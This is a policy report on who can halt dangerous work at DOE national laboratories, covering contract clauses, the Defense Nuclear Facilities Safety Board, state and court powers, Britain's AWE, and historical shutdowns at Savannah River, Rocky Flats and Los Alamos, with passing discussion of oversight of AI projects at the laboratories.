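If the safety clause were revised, the Los Alamos contracting officer could probably put the new version into the contract without Triad's consent. Clause H-13 lets her update FAR and DEAR clauses on her own when law, regulation or policy changes. H-13 doesn't seem to cover F-2, which is a clause NNSA wrote for its contracts, not a FAR or DEAR clause.

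On 13 August 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) announced new operating directives for its laboratories, plants and sites, including changes to its safety directives. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presented them as a way to remove outdated and duplicative requirements while keeping strong protections for workers and the public. The effort was formerly called Project Velocity, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026). In the first phase, DOE revised or canceled about 58 directives, 34 of which were in the contract for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to the lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026).

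In November, lawmakers asked DOE's acting inspector general to investigate. In their letter, they count 46 revised directives and four canceled ones (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They fear that DOE has weakened safety protections and eliminated both standardized reporting of accidents and injuries and formal ways to resolve disputes. They also want to know whether contractors proposed or drafted any of the new language. They asked for a briefing on the planned review within 30 days, so the briefing is due later in December 2026.

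DOE's directives bind a contractor through its contract. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* shows that on 18 August, five days after DOE's announcement, the contract gained new orders on facility safety, quality assurance and accelerator safety. The order on integrated safety management, which complements the DEAR safety clause, did not change. The same modification removed order 442.2, which had set up a formal process for employees to press technical disagreements about safety. An engineer who thought a restart was premature could have used that process even if he couldn't point to an imminent danger. It may be one of the dispute procedures that worry the lawmakers.

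Other changes are still being added to contracts. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 422.1A* (2026), a new order dated 5 August on the conduct of operations, must be included in the management and operating contracts to which it applies.

DOE also proposed in January 2026 to loosen the worker safety regulation at sites under its Office of Nuclear Energy, including all of the operating contractor's work at Idaho National Laboratory. Contractors there would no longer need DOE's approval for their worker safety programs, and many detailed requirements would become guidance. DOE argued that this would cut paperwork and let contractors follow current industry standards. Section 851.20, which includes the right to stop work, is not among the provisions that would cease to apply.

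The proposal could still indirectly affect workers' right to stop work. Workers have to follow the contractor's procedures when they stop work, and DOE would no longer approve the program containing those procedures in advance. The head of the local DOE office could also grant exceptions to "any requirement" of the regulation, which only an under secretary can do under the existing rules. Read literally, "any requirement" would include the right to stop work, though DOE gave no sign of intending that.

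DOE's safety directives for a program to build experimental reactors drew more public attention. DOE rewrote them and shared them with the companies involved before the public could see them, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, objected that DOE had replaced hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with vague standards that would be hard to enforce. These directives are separate from the general ones for the laboratories, but the episode shows how much more easily DOE can change a directive than a regulation such as 10 CFR 851, for which it normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments.

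### One event, from the first call to restart

Suppose a technician in a plutonium building at Los Alamos sees a colleague heating metal in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. A gauge shows that the pressure inside is no longer lower than in the room, so radioactive dust could leak out.

The technician tells his colleague to stop. F-2 and the worker safety regulation both allow him to do this without a supervisor's permission. The colleague turns off the furnace in the order the procedure requires, because an abrupt shutdown might create a new hazard. They have now halted one task, and they leave the room and report the problem.

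The building's operations manager, who also works for Triad, then has to decide whether the problem extends beyond the first glovebox. If other gloveboxes share the same ventilation, he may stop work in all of them. Triad's engineers check whether the safety analysis covered this kind of failure. If they suspect it didn't, Triad must notify DOE and keep the affected work in a safe condition.

Triad also contacts the contracting officer. NNSA staff can inspect the room and question the operators, because the contract gives them complete access to facilities, information and personnel. The contracting officer might decide that Triad is handling the problem and issue no order. She could instead issue a general stop-work order, which would start the 90-day period, or use the safety clause if Triad had neglected the ventilation.

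If only the gauge was broken, Triad may be able to restart the work the same day, once it has replaced the gauge and confirmed that the ventilation was working all along. If the contracting officer had issued an order, she would have to lift it first.

If the ventilation had failed in a way that nobody had analyzed, Triad would need much longer, because it would have to repair the system, send DOE its evaluation and perhaps get approval for a revised safety basis. If an NNSA official had shut the building down for safety reasons, the restart might also require a readiness review. The contracting officer, the official responsible for the safety basis and the startup authorization authority could each delay the restart, but none could approve it alone. Once the restart was approved, Triad's staff would turn the equipment back on.

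The technician who called the stop has no formal vote on the restart. He can decline to return to the glovebox if he reasonably believes it is still imminently dangerous. If he only thinks the repair is poor and will fail in a year or two, he can complain to his managers or to DOE's employee concerns program, but a complaint doesn't by itself hold up the restart.

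## Can anyone outside the department and its contractor force a halt?

Everyone who could delay the restart of that glovebox worked for Triad or for DOE. No outsider has a general power to halt dangerous work at a DOE laboratory, apart from the emergency stop that any federal employee may call at sites such as Los Alamos. An independent safety board inspects the nuclear weapons sites, but it can only give advice, and since October 2025 it has had too few members to do so formally. State environmental regulators and federal courts can stop activities that break particular laws, and Congress can cut off funding.

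### How the department came to regulate itself

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the weapons laboratories under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 act opened nuclear power to private companies, and the commission then had to both promote the industry and license its reactors. Critics thought it could not do both honestly. Congress broke up the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, and the weapons sites went to a research agency that became part of DOE in 1977.

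The split removed the conflict of interest for power companies but not for weapons. DOE's own nuclear sites don't need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with a few exceptions, mostly for waste storage. DOE regulates the nuclear safety of its major facilities under its own legal authority, according to *970.2303-2 General*, a section of its procurement rules. Federal law describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of the defense nuclear facilities.

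Self-regulation has a practical advantage, because a licensing dispute can't interrupt warhead production. But during the Cold War, the government shielded the weapons plants from outside scrutiny to maximize production, and workers and neighboring communities suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). The association campaigns on these issues, but GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) also describes a period when production took priority over safety.

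### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, lawmakers doubted that DOE could keep its weapons sites safe without outside oversight. In 1988 they created the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It has about 110 staff and oversees roughly 100 facilities at 10 sites. Resident inspectors at five of the sites, including Los Alamos, watch the work and write weekly reports that the board publishes.

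The board oversees nuclear facilities that DOE runs for national security, as well as certain stores of nuclear waste. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) lists the exclusions, which include naval reactors and the transport of nuclear explosives. The board also doesn't oversee the safety of the weapons themselves. A computing center isn't a defense nuclear facility even if it does classified work at a weapons laboratory, so the board doesn't oversee the AI models on Venado.

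The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can investigate accidents and unsafe practices at the facilities it oversees, hold hearings and subpoena witnesses. It also reviews the designs of new facilities, but the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* bars it from delaying their construction. It acts mainly by making formal recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who can refuse them.

The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* requires the board to show the secretary a draft at least 30 days before it issues a recommendation. The board then publishes the final version, apart from anything classified, and the secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it. If he rejects it, the board must reaffirm or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, which he must publish with his reasons and report to Congress. The board can't appeal, and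 the work can continue throughout.

Accepting a recommendation doesn't stop anything immediately either. The secretary has 90 days to write a plan and normally another year to carry it out. If he decides the plan is unaffordable or would interfere with meeting stockpile requirements, he must report this to the president and Congress.

A faster procedure applies to an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety. The board sends its recommendation to the president and the secretary at the same time, without a draft or a comment period. The secretary gives the president his own opinion, and the president decides. The law sets no deadline for this. Even if the secretary wanted to ignore a warning, it would still reach the president, who appointed him.

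The board's influence therefore depends on publicity and on DOE's wish to avoid a public quarrel. This pressure does not always work. DOE rejected a 2019 recommendation on the Savannah River tritium facilities, which handle a radioactive gas used in warheads. The board then required annual reports on safety improvements there, and DOE missed the one due in April 2026.

A resident inspector at Los Alamos has one stronger power under the laboratory's contract. Clause F-2 allows any federal employee to stop imminently dangerous work, and the board's inspectors are federal employees. But in March 2026 two senior DOE officials told the department's field offices that board staff have no authority to direct changes in operations and that the offices may disregard such directions. Their memo doesn't mention F-2 and can't amend Triad's contract. An inspector who saw an imminent danger could presumably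 still stop the work, though he might first have to argue that he has the authority.

### The fight over access

An inspector can't warn about work he isn't allowed to see, and DOE and the board have fought over access twice since 2018.

The first dispute began in May 2018 with DOE Order 140.1. According to the *public comment on nuclear safety boards access to information* (2018) from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, the order redefined "public health and safety" to cover only people beyond a site's boundaries, which would have kept the board from making recommendations about workers. *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* (Leone, 2019) reported that board staff were soon unable to get into some meetings. Congress responded in December 2019 by adding the safety of employees and contractors to the board's mission and requiring "prompt and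 unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. Under the change, the secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) concluded that parts of Order 140.1 had been inconsistent with the law, and DOE replaced the order in June 2020.

In the March 2026 memo, two officials reopened the argument by telling field offices not to give the board draft standards or other "predecisional" documents, and to send doubtful requests to headquarters before answering them. They argued that board staff had sometimes asked for more than the law allows, and that DOE must protect the president's and secretary's privileges. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) objected in its 29 April reply that DOE was again deciding for itself what the board needed to see.

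DOE is right that the board can't direct operations and has no authority over non-nuclear buildings. DOE's case for withholding drafts is much weaker. The 2019 amendments forbid the board to publish "deliberative process information" that it gets from DOE, and Congress would have had little reason to include that ban if the board weren't entitled to such information.

The effect on inspections was considerable. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress it had met no refusals in the first half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it reported eight and called its access problems the worst in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). NNSA refused to hand over the technical reviews behind its decision to permanently exempt two projects at Pantex, the Texas warhead assembly plant, from the safety-basis rules. The board also had to abandon a review of the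 electrical testers used on nuclear explosives there. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* that the dispute was still unresolved at the Nevada test site in late November.

### A board with one member

The board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It has not had full membership since before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). It lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Thomas Summers left in October 2025 at the end of his second term, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027 (*DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, Nuclear News, 2025). In November 2026 the Arms Control Association was still complaining that the White House had not nominated enough members.

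For the first year without a quorum, the U.S. Code lets the chair issue recommendations if another member agrees. After Summers left, there was no other member to agree, and the year ended in January 2026 anyway. The president is supposed to nominate a replacement within 180 days of the end of a member's term or explain the delay to a Senate committee, but he faces no penalty if he does neither.

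Lee can still write letters, and the staff still inspect. But without a formal recommendation, the secretary has no duty to publicly accept or reject the board's advice. The emergency procedure also starts with a formal recommendation, so the board has probably lost its official way to reach the president. Some DOE officials have argued that the missing quorum also excuses them from answering the board's other requests. The board disputes this.

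The president can therefore stop the board from giving formal advice by not appointing members. An outside body for AI would have the same weakness if it needed a quorum and the president chose its members.

### Environmental regulators and the courts

State environmental agencies have enforcement powers at federal sites, but only over a narrow range of activities. Congress has made federal facilities follow state rules on hazardous waste, and since 1992 states have been able to fine them for violations. A state can also withhold a permit to store or treat waste, and a laboratory that can't do either eventually has to stop producing it. States can't regulate purely radioactive hazards, which Congress reserved for the federal government. Federal investigators can also enforce environmental law, as the FBI did when it raided the Rocky Flats weapons plant in 1989.

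New Mexico uses its waste permits to put pressure on DOE. *State official's latest Washington trip renews pressure on DOE over Los Alamos waste* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the state's environment secretary, James Kenney, went to Washington in July 2026 to press officials about old radioactive waste at Los Alamos and changes to the permit for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground repository near Carlsbad. A month earlier, he had warned state lawmakers that the Trump administration might curtail New Mexico's oversight of federal sites, according to Raw Story's *Whistleblower sounds alarm as Trump moves to silence nuclear watchdogs* (2026).

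A state could use air-quality rules against an AI data center's gas turbines, or water rules against its cooling system. Either might shut down the computers for a while, but wouldn't give the state any authority to ask what they were training.

A federal court can order a halt directly, as one did at Los Alamos in 1995. Two local groups sued because DOE was building an X-ray facility for weapons research without a full environmental impact statement. The judge stopped construction for more than a year, until DOE had finished the statement. Such lawsuits have limits. The court required DOE to study the consequences, after which DOE was free to build. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in environmental reviews, which makes a similar order harder to get.

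Courts also can't act unless someone sues. The plaintiff has to show a concrete injury and know enough about the project to describe it, and few people outside a classified AI project could do either.

### Inspectors general and Congress

DOE's inspector general can audit programs, subpoena documents and investigate crimes, but can't order a laboratory to stop work. If the inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the secretary must send the report to Congress within seven days. President Trump dismissed DOE's inspector general in January 2025. In a November 2026 letter posted on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked the acting inspector general, Sarah Nelson, to review DOE's new safety directives and whether they weaken the department's legal authority to oversee its contractors. Even if she finds that they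 do, the directives would stay in force.

Congress has the most powerful outside means of forcing a halt because it controls funding. In 1993 it canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that a contractor was building for DOE in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion. It can also bar an agency from spending money on a particular activity. Both steps usually require a majority in each chamber and the president's signature, so they are better suited to ending a program than to stopping a training run that goes wrong overnight. If the project were secret, only a few members of Congress might know it existed.

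A lapse in funding can weaken federal oversight without halting the work. When Congress failed to pass a budget in time for fiscal year 2026, NNSA furloughed most of its federal employees, but its contractors kept running nuclear operations, according to a letter of 22 April from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026). Many of the furloughed employees were responsible for overseeing that work.

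### When state law reaches a federal contractor

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and courts have long held that this bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations. A contractor at a government-owned site gets part of this protection.

In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled on a claim by a worker who broke his ankle in a fall at the Portsmouth uranium plant in Ohio, the site where SB Energy is now building a data center. Ohio gives injured workers extra compensation if the employer broke a state safety rule. The contractor, Goodyear Atomic, argued that making it pay would amount to regulating a federal facility. The Court accepted that a state can't directly regulate such a facility, even one run by a contractor, unless Congress has clearly authorized it. But it found that Congress had done so through a 1936 law that applies state workers'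 compensation laws to federal property, so Goodyear Atomic had to pay.

*United States v. Washington* (2022) concerned the same 1936 law but had the opposite result. Washington State had made it easier for contract workers at Hanford, a former plutonium site, to get compensation for cancer and other illnesses by presuming that their work had caused the illness. The state law covered only people doing federal work at Hanford. The Court unanimously struck it down because Congress had let states apply their general compensation laws to federal sites but had not clearly let them treat the government and its contractors worse than everyone else.

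A state law is least open to legal challenge when it applies to all employers and only raises the contractor's costs. In 1982, for example, the Supreme Court let New Mexico tax the contractors working at Los Alamos and Sandia. A law that controls how the contractor does the government's work needs clear permission from Congress, even if it applies to all employers.

### Would the state AI laws apply?

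Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

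California, New York and Illinois all have DOE laboratories. Illinois may matter most, because Solstice, the 100,000-chip machine, is going to Argonne. If the laboratory's contractor trained a frontier model on it, the state would first have to show that the contractor was the developer. The contractor could argue that DOE was the developer and that its own staff only carried out DOE's instructions. The size requirement would probably be less of an obstacle. California and New York count a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and several laboratories receive more than that from DOE each year, although a contractor might dispute whether reimbursed costs are revenue.

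Federal immunity would be a bigger problem for the states. Their best argument is that the AI laws treat federal contractors like any other developer, and so avoid the discrimination that made Washington's law invalid. They could add that publishing a safety framework doesn't prevent the contractor from doing anything DOE wants. The contractor would answer that these laws govern how it develops and monitors the government's own model, and that Congress has never authorized states to regulate that work. A federal appeals court accepted a related argument in 2022, when it ruled that California could not apply its ban on private detention centers to companies running them for federal immigration authorities.

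The contractor has the better case, at least for a model that DOE owns and uses itself. California's law doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's federal contract, so DOE could exempt a California laboratory from parts of the law by writing incompatible terms into the contract. Congress could settle the question for all three states, and some pending federal AI bills would override state rules.

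The outcome differs for a company that also sells its models commercially. OpenAI must follow California's law for the models it offers to the public, even if a copy of one runs at Los Alamos.

Even a complete victory for the states would not give them the power to halt the project. Their laws mainly require developers to disclose information, and the states enforce them with fines. A report from Argonne might alert people who could stop the project, but the developer could redact it to protect national security.

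### Britain's licensed weapons sites

Britain has had a contractor-run weapons program that an outside regulator could shut down. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London. The Ministry of Defence owned the sites and hired private companies to run them from 1993 until 2021. The last operator was a consortium of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs.

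In Britain, bringing in a contractor led to more outside control, the reverse of what happened in the United States. Under British law, a company needs a license to operate a nuclear site, but the Crown doesn't need one for its own sites. AWE's operating company has held nuclear site licenses since 1997. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which enforces them, answered to a different ministry from the one that wanted the warheads.

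Condition 31 of the standard license lets the regulator, an outside body, direct the operator to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site by a date the regulator sets. The operator can't restart it without the regulator's consent. The regulator still needs the operator's staff to carry out the shutdown, as DOE would.

The license doesn't cover the safety of the warhead design, which a separate regulator inside the Ministry of Defence oversaw. American law similarly keeps the weapons themselves out of the safety board's remit. A government that copied this arrangement for AI might license the data center but leave the model to the department that ordered it, although the model might be more dangerous.

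The British government announced in November 2020 that it would end the contract and take AWE back into direct ownership. It thought the commercial arrangement had become an obstacle to more flexibility in managing the nuclear deterrent and to better value for money. It did not cite the power to order a shutdown as a reason. Earlier that year the National Audit Office had reported that a new warhead assembly building at Burghfield was more than £1 billion over budget and six years late.

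On 1 July 2021 the ministry took over the shares of AWE, the operating company. Because AWE remained a company, it still needed its site licenses, and the regulator kept its power to shut the sites down.

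## What happened when dangerous laboratory work was halted, or was not?

Federal officials could have halted the dangerous work in all five cases below, but they rarely gave a formal order. At Savannah River in 1988 and at Los Alamos in 2004 and 2013, the contractor halted the work itself, in two of those cases after federal officials had pressed it to. At Rocky Flats, the department suspended production only after the FBI had raided the plant. In 2014, nobody stopped Los Alamos from sending out the drum that burst in New Mexico's nuclear waste repository.

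| Case | Who could have ordered a halt | Who did | Who paid | Who decided on restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River reactor, 1988 | DuPont, DOE's local office and, in an emergency, a DOE assistant secretary | DuPont, with DOE's agreement | The government | DOE, which never restarted it |
| Rocky Flats, 1989 | Rockwell and DOE | DOE, after the FBI's raid | The government; Rockwell paid a fine | DOE, which never resumed production |
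| Los Alamos, 2004 | The director and NNSA | The director | The government; the contractor lost two-thirds of its fee | Laboratory managers for low-risk work, the director and NNSA jointly for the rest |
| Los Alamos plutonium facility, 2013 | The director and NNSA | The director, after a call from NNSA | The government | The director at first, with formal readiness assessments later |
| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, 2014 | The Los Alamos contractor and the federal offices overseeing its waste | No one, until the drum had burst | The government; the contractor lost most of its fee | DOE, with the state's agreement |

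### Savannah River, 1988

DuPont ran DOE's last three reactors for making weapons materials, at the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina. In April 1988 DOE shut down one of them, P reactor, to check whether its supports could withstand an earthquake. The job should have taken two weeks but took four months. GAO described the restart to Congress in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River* (Peach, 1988).

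The manager of DOE's local office authorized the restart on 6 August. His staff had reviewed the reactor's readiness, but they concentrated on the earthquake repairs and did not consider how four idle months would affect the core. The core already held about 70 percent of the tritium it was supposed to produce. Tritium slowly decays into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and makes a chain reaction harder to sustain.

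The next day, operators began withdrawing the control rods. A DuPont engineer had predicted how far the rods would have to move before the chain reaction sustained itself. The reaction didn't start at that position, so the operators kept withdrawing the rods. It started much later than the engineer had predicted.

Engineers measure this kind of discrepancy in "dollars" of reactivity, which describes how close a reactor is to sustaining a steady power level. A safe increase in power takes a few cents. The operators couldn't account for $4, about one and a half times the largest gap ever seen at the site. If that much reactivity had suddenly returned, it would have damaged the reactor before anyone could control it. A commercial reactor would have had to shut down over a gap a little over a third as large.

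The supervisor and the engineer discussed the problem briefly and carried on. DOE had nobody in the control room, and its policy didn't require anyone to be there. That evening the missed prediction came up in a routine call to a DuPont superintendent, who didn't consider it a safety issue. By the following morning the reactor had reached 90 percent of its authorized power. Then xenon, another neutron absorber, built up in the core and the power fell. The operators pulled out more rods until they reached the limit, then shut the reactor down at about 5 a.m. on 9 August.

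DOE could have kept the reactor shut, but approved another restart the same day. A DuPont physicist had attributed the problem to helium-3, and DOE accepted his explanation. Nobody at DuPont or DOE had reviewed his analysis, and the head of DOE's local safety branch told GAO that his group didn't have the expertise to verify it. DOE learned on 15 August, when the reactor had been running again for five days, that helium-3 explained only about half of the gap.

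By then DOE's headquarters safety office had sent a team to investigate. The reactor's staff told the team they would do the same thing again, and the team recommended a shutdown. The assistant secretary in charge of the office could order one only if there was a "clear and present danger." He told GAO he had decided there was and had asked his staff to prepare the order. But the team didn't know he agreed. They believed the department had decided to send DuPont a stern letter instead, felt "backed in a corner" and withdrew their recommendation. When the assistant secretary heard that, he dropped the order.

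On 17 August DuPont received the letter, which required it to keep the power steady and respond to DOE's concerns within 48 hours. DuPont proposed shutting the reactor down so that it could concentrate on those concerns. DOE agreed, and the reactor was off that evening. The assistant secretary had also phoned the local manager to say he thought the reactor should be shut down. He called after speaking to the chairman of DOE's advisory committee on nuclear safety, who had first heard about the trouble from a newspaper reporter.

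GAO concluded that the reactor had never been out of control and that nobody had been in danger, but it objected that the operators had kept going without knowing this. Peach told Congress that "the contractors are really in control, rather than DOE." The department had been warned, since a task force recommended better training in reactor technology in 1981 and DOE's safety office repeated the advice in 1986. The training nevertheless gave way to "higher priority work."

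DuPont expected the shutdown to last 48 days, but P reactor never ran again. The other two reactors were also down for safety reasons that year, and Westinghouse replaced DuPont in 1989. GAO (1991) reported that DOE had improved its oversight but that changing attitudes to safety might take longer than preparing the reactors. GAO also noted that DOE planned to restart K reactor that summer and L reactor in early 1992, and to keep P reactor only on standby. DOE spent about $1.5 billion on K reactor before giving up on it too in 1993, with at least 1,200 layoffs, according to The Washington Post's *Savannah River Reactor to Stay Shut* (1993).

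### Rocky Flats, 1989

The department and its contractor settled the matter at Savannah River between themselves, but other federal agencies intervened at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. On 6 June 1989, nearly 100 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, looking for evidence that it had illegally stored and disposed of hazardous waste. It was the Justice Department's first criminal investigation of such a facility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Plant Target of Federal Raid* (1989). The agents took 135 boxes of records from the plant, which Rockwell International ran, and another 49 from DOE's offices in Albuquerque, according to Exchange Monitor's later article *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*.

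The raid was a search for evidence, not an order to stop production. Attorney General Dick Thornburgh said it didn't signal any major new safety or health concern. But afterward DOE suspended all nuclear operations, and production never resumed. DOE replaced Rockwell with another company, EG&G, in January 1990.

*Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003), a history published by DOE, describes the disadvantages of stopping production so suddenly. The plant remained dangerous because it still held large quantities of plutonium and other hazardous substances, and most of the expense continued because DOE had to keep paying a sizable workforce to look after them.

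A special grand jury spent two years hearing more than 110 witnesses. It voted to indict Rockwell, five of the company's employees and three DOE employees, according to A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado. The prosecutors made a deal with the company instead. On 26 March 1992 Rockwell agreed to plead guilty to ten environmental crimes and pay $18.5 million, and the government promised not to bring further environmental charges, as Calhoun, in *Wake-up Call*, recounts. The government prosecuted none of the eight people. (Neighbors of the plant brought their own lawsuit.)

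Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) accused DOE of conspiring with its contractor, Rockwell, to break environmental laws and described the two, together with EG&G, as an "on-going criminal enterprise." The prosecutors had justified the plea bargain by citing a lack of evidence, according to High Country News. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* reported that a House subcommittee that reviewed the case thought the prosecutors had been too quick to settle.

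It is hard to tell who was right about the department. A grand jury doesn't hear a full defense, so its accusations are weaker evidence than a conviction. But the plea bargain kept the case against the DOE employees from going to trial.

The fine was the second largest that the federal government had ever collected for pollution. Westword's *Trouble at Plutoniumville* reports that environmentalists still complained it was smaller than the bonuses Rockwell had earned for running the plant. DOE set those bonuses using its own ratings of Rockwell's performance. If the environmentalists were right, a contractor could maintain production despite violations and earn more in DOE bonuses for doing so than it later paid in fines.

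### Los Alamos, 2004

In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos, G. Peter Nanos, halted almost all work at the laboratory. On 7 July staff had reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who wasn't wearing the required eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to hide what had happened.

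Nanos stopped all work with classified disks and drives on 15 July and the rest of the laboratory the next day. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), he consulted NNSA and the University of California, which held the contract, but made the decision himself. NNSA at first questioned whether a director had the authority to halt the laboratory, but later agreed that running the site prudently could include suspending work until it was safe.

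The laboratory and NNSA then divided the work into 384 activities and rated the risk of each. They needed different approvals to restart.

| Risk | Number of activities | Examples | Who approved the restart | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | A laboratory associate director | Almost all by mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | The director and NNSA's site manager | Almost all between late August and November 2004 |
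| High | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified disks | The director and NNSA's site manager | Almost all between October 2004 and February 2005 |

Work with classified disks and drives also needed the approval of the deputy secretary of energy. The halt officially ended on 27 May 2005, more than ten months after it began. Nanos had called the halt without a federal order, but NNSA could veto the restart of the riskier work.

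Some urgent work never stopped. The laboratory and NNSA made exceptions for explosive tests on a key warhead, for a shipment of nuclear fuel to France and for an employee who was setting up radiation detectors for the Athens Olympics. Los Alamos scientists also continued their tests at other sites, under those sites' safety rules. Researchers at other laboratories could still use the supercomputers, but Los Alamos scientists couldn't do classified computing until mid-September.

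The missing disks had never existed. Someone had entered inventory numbers for disks that were never made, and employees had later falsified records to cover up the mistake. By mid-August, reports were circulating that the disks were imaginary, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reported that the laboratory told Congress it might have solved the mystery quickly if two employees hadn't falsified an inventory sheet. More than a dozen employees were suspended or dismissed, according to Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management*.

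Nobody knows what the halt cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million and NNSA $370 million, mainly because they counted labor differently. GAO illustrated the difference with a hypothetical unit that spends $10,000 a day on labor, with 40 percent going to low-risk work, 50 percent to moderate-risk work and 10 percent to high-risk work. Once the low-risk and moderate-risk work had resumed, the laboratory would count only the remaining $1,000 a day as a cost of the halt. NNSA would count the full $10,000 a day until the last activity had resumed.

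NNSA knew that its method exaggerated the cost and presented its figure as an upper bound. The laboratory's figure was too low, partly because it left out much of the cost of support staff. Adding the omitted cost would have raised the figure to about $155 million. NNSA told the laboratory two weeks into the halt to track the costs, but the laboratory didn't set up separate accounting codes until January 2005. It said that correcting time records back to October would take 16,000 staff hours.

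The government paid nearly all of the cost. GAO thought this was reasonable, in part because NNSA's own staff had taken part in every key decision. In April 2005 NNSA moved to refuse $14.3 million, including $8 million in staff costs for the first two days, and the two sides were still negotiating when GAO published its report that November.

NNSA also cut the university's fee for the year from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million, less than the $3.5 million that was supposed to be fixed. NNSA (2005) called the reduction the largest ever imposed on a national laboratory. But the $5.8 million the university lost was under 5 percent of even the laboratory's own estimate of the cost.

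Nanos had good reasons to act. In the year to June 2004 the laboratory had 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents, compared with 81 in fiscal year 2002. Electrical accidents had nearly killed workers twice. Reviews during the halt found more than 3,400 problems, and the laboratory had to fix 430 of them before the affected work could restart.

The halt was probably still too broad. Those 430 problems seem to have come from the reviews of the 43 moderate and high-risk activities, so a halt limited to those activities might have uncovered the problems without interrupting the other 341. NNSA's site manager had discussed a series of smaller halts with the laboratory before July, but they hadn't agreed on a plan. The breadth of the halt also meant that Sandia couldn't build 300 components for nuclear weapons, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part, and that some international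 nuclear inspectors went into the field without their training.

Most of the delayed programs had caught up by the end of September 2005. The laboratory's habits were harder to change, and GAO counted at least three further serious accidents after the halt began in which workers hadn't followed procedures.

### The Los Alamos plutonium facility, 2013

The next big halt at Los Alamos covered only one building, the plutonium facility PF-4, but parts of the halt lasted much longer. PF-4 was the only place in the country that could make the plutonium cores of warheads or cut up old ones to see how they were aging. Too much plutonium too close together can start a chain reaction and release a lethal burst of radiation, so criticality safety engineers work out how much can safely be in one place, and in what shape.

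By 2013 only one of these engineers, a junior one, was still qualified at PF-4, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017). Reviewers had been reporting weaknesses in the criticality program since 2005. The facility broke its criticality rules 15 times in the first half of 2013, about as many times as in the whole of 2011 or 2012, according to a trade press article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, which monitors the laboratory. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2013), whose staff inspected the program that May, wrote that some of the deficiencies were "long standing" and reflected poor federal oversight as well as the contractor's failings.

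The laboratory first stopped work in one room, where the board's staff had found nuclear material stored against the rules. On 27 June the director, Charles McMillan, extended the pause to the whole building.

The laboratory said that McMillan had acted after talking to operations staff and considering recent assessments. Neile Miller, then the acting head of NNSA, told the Center for Public Integrity that four federal experts had warned her about the danger, and that she had phoned McMillan and recommended shutting the plutonium operations down immediately. She said he was "reluctant" because he believed the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working, but he had agreed by the end of the call. The facility closed within a day. McMillan declined to be interviewed, so hers is the only account of the call.

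Miller's agency could have had a contracting officer order the halt, but persuading the director was presumably quicker and less confrontational. It also left the laboratory in charge of the restart, at least at first.

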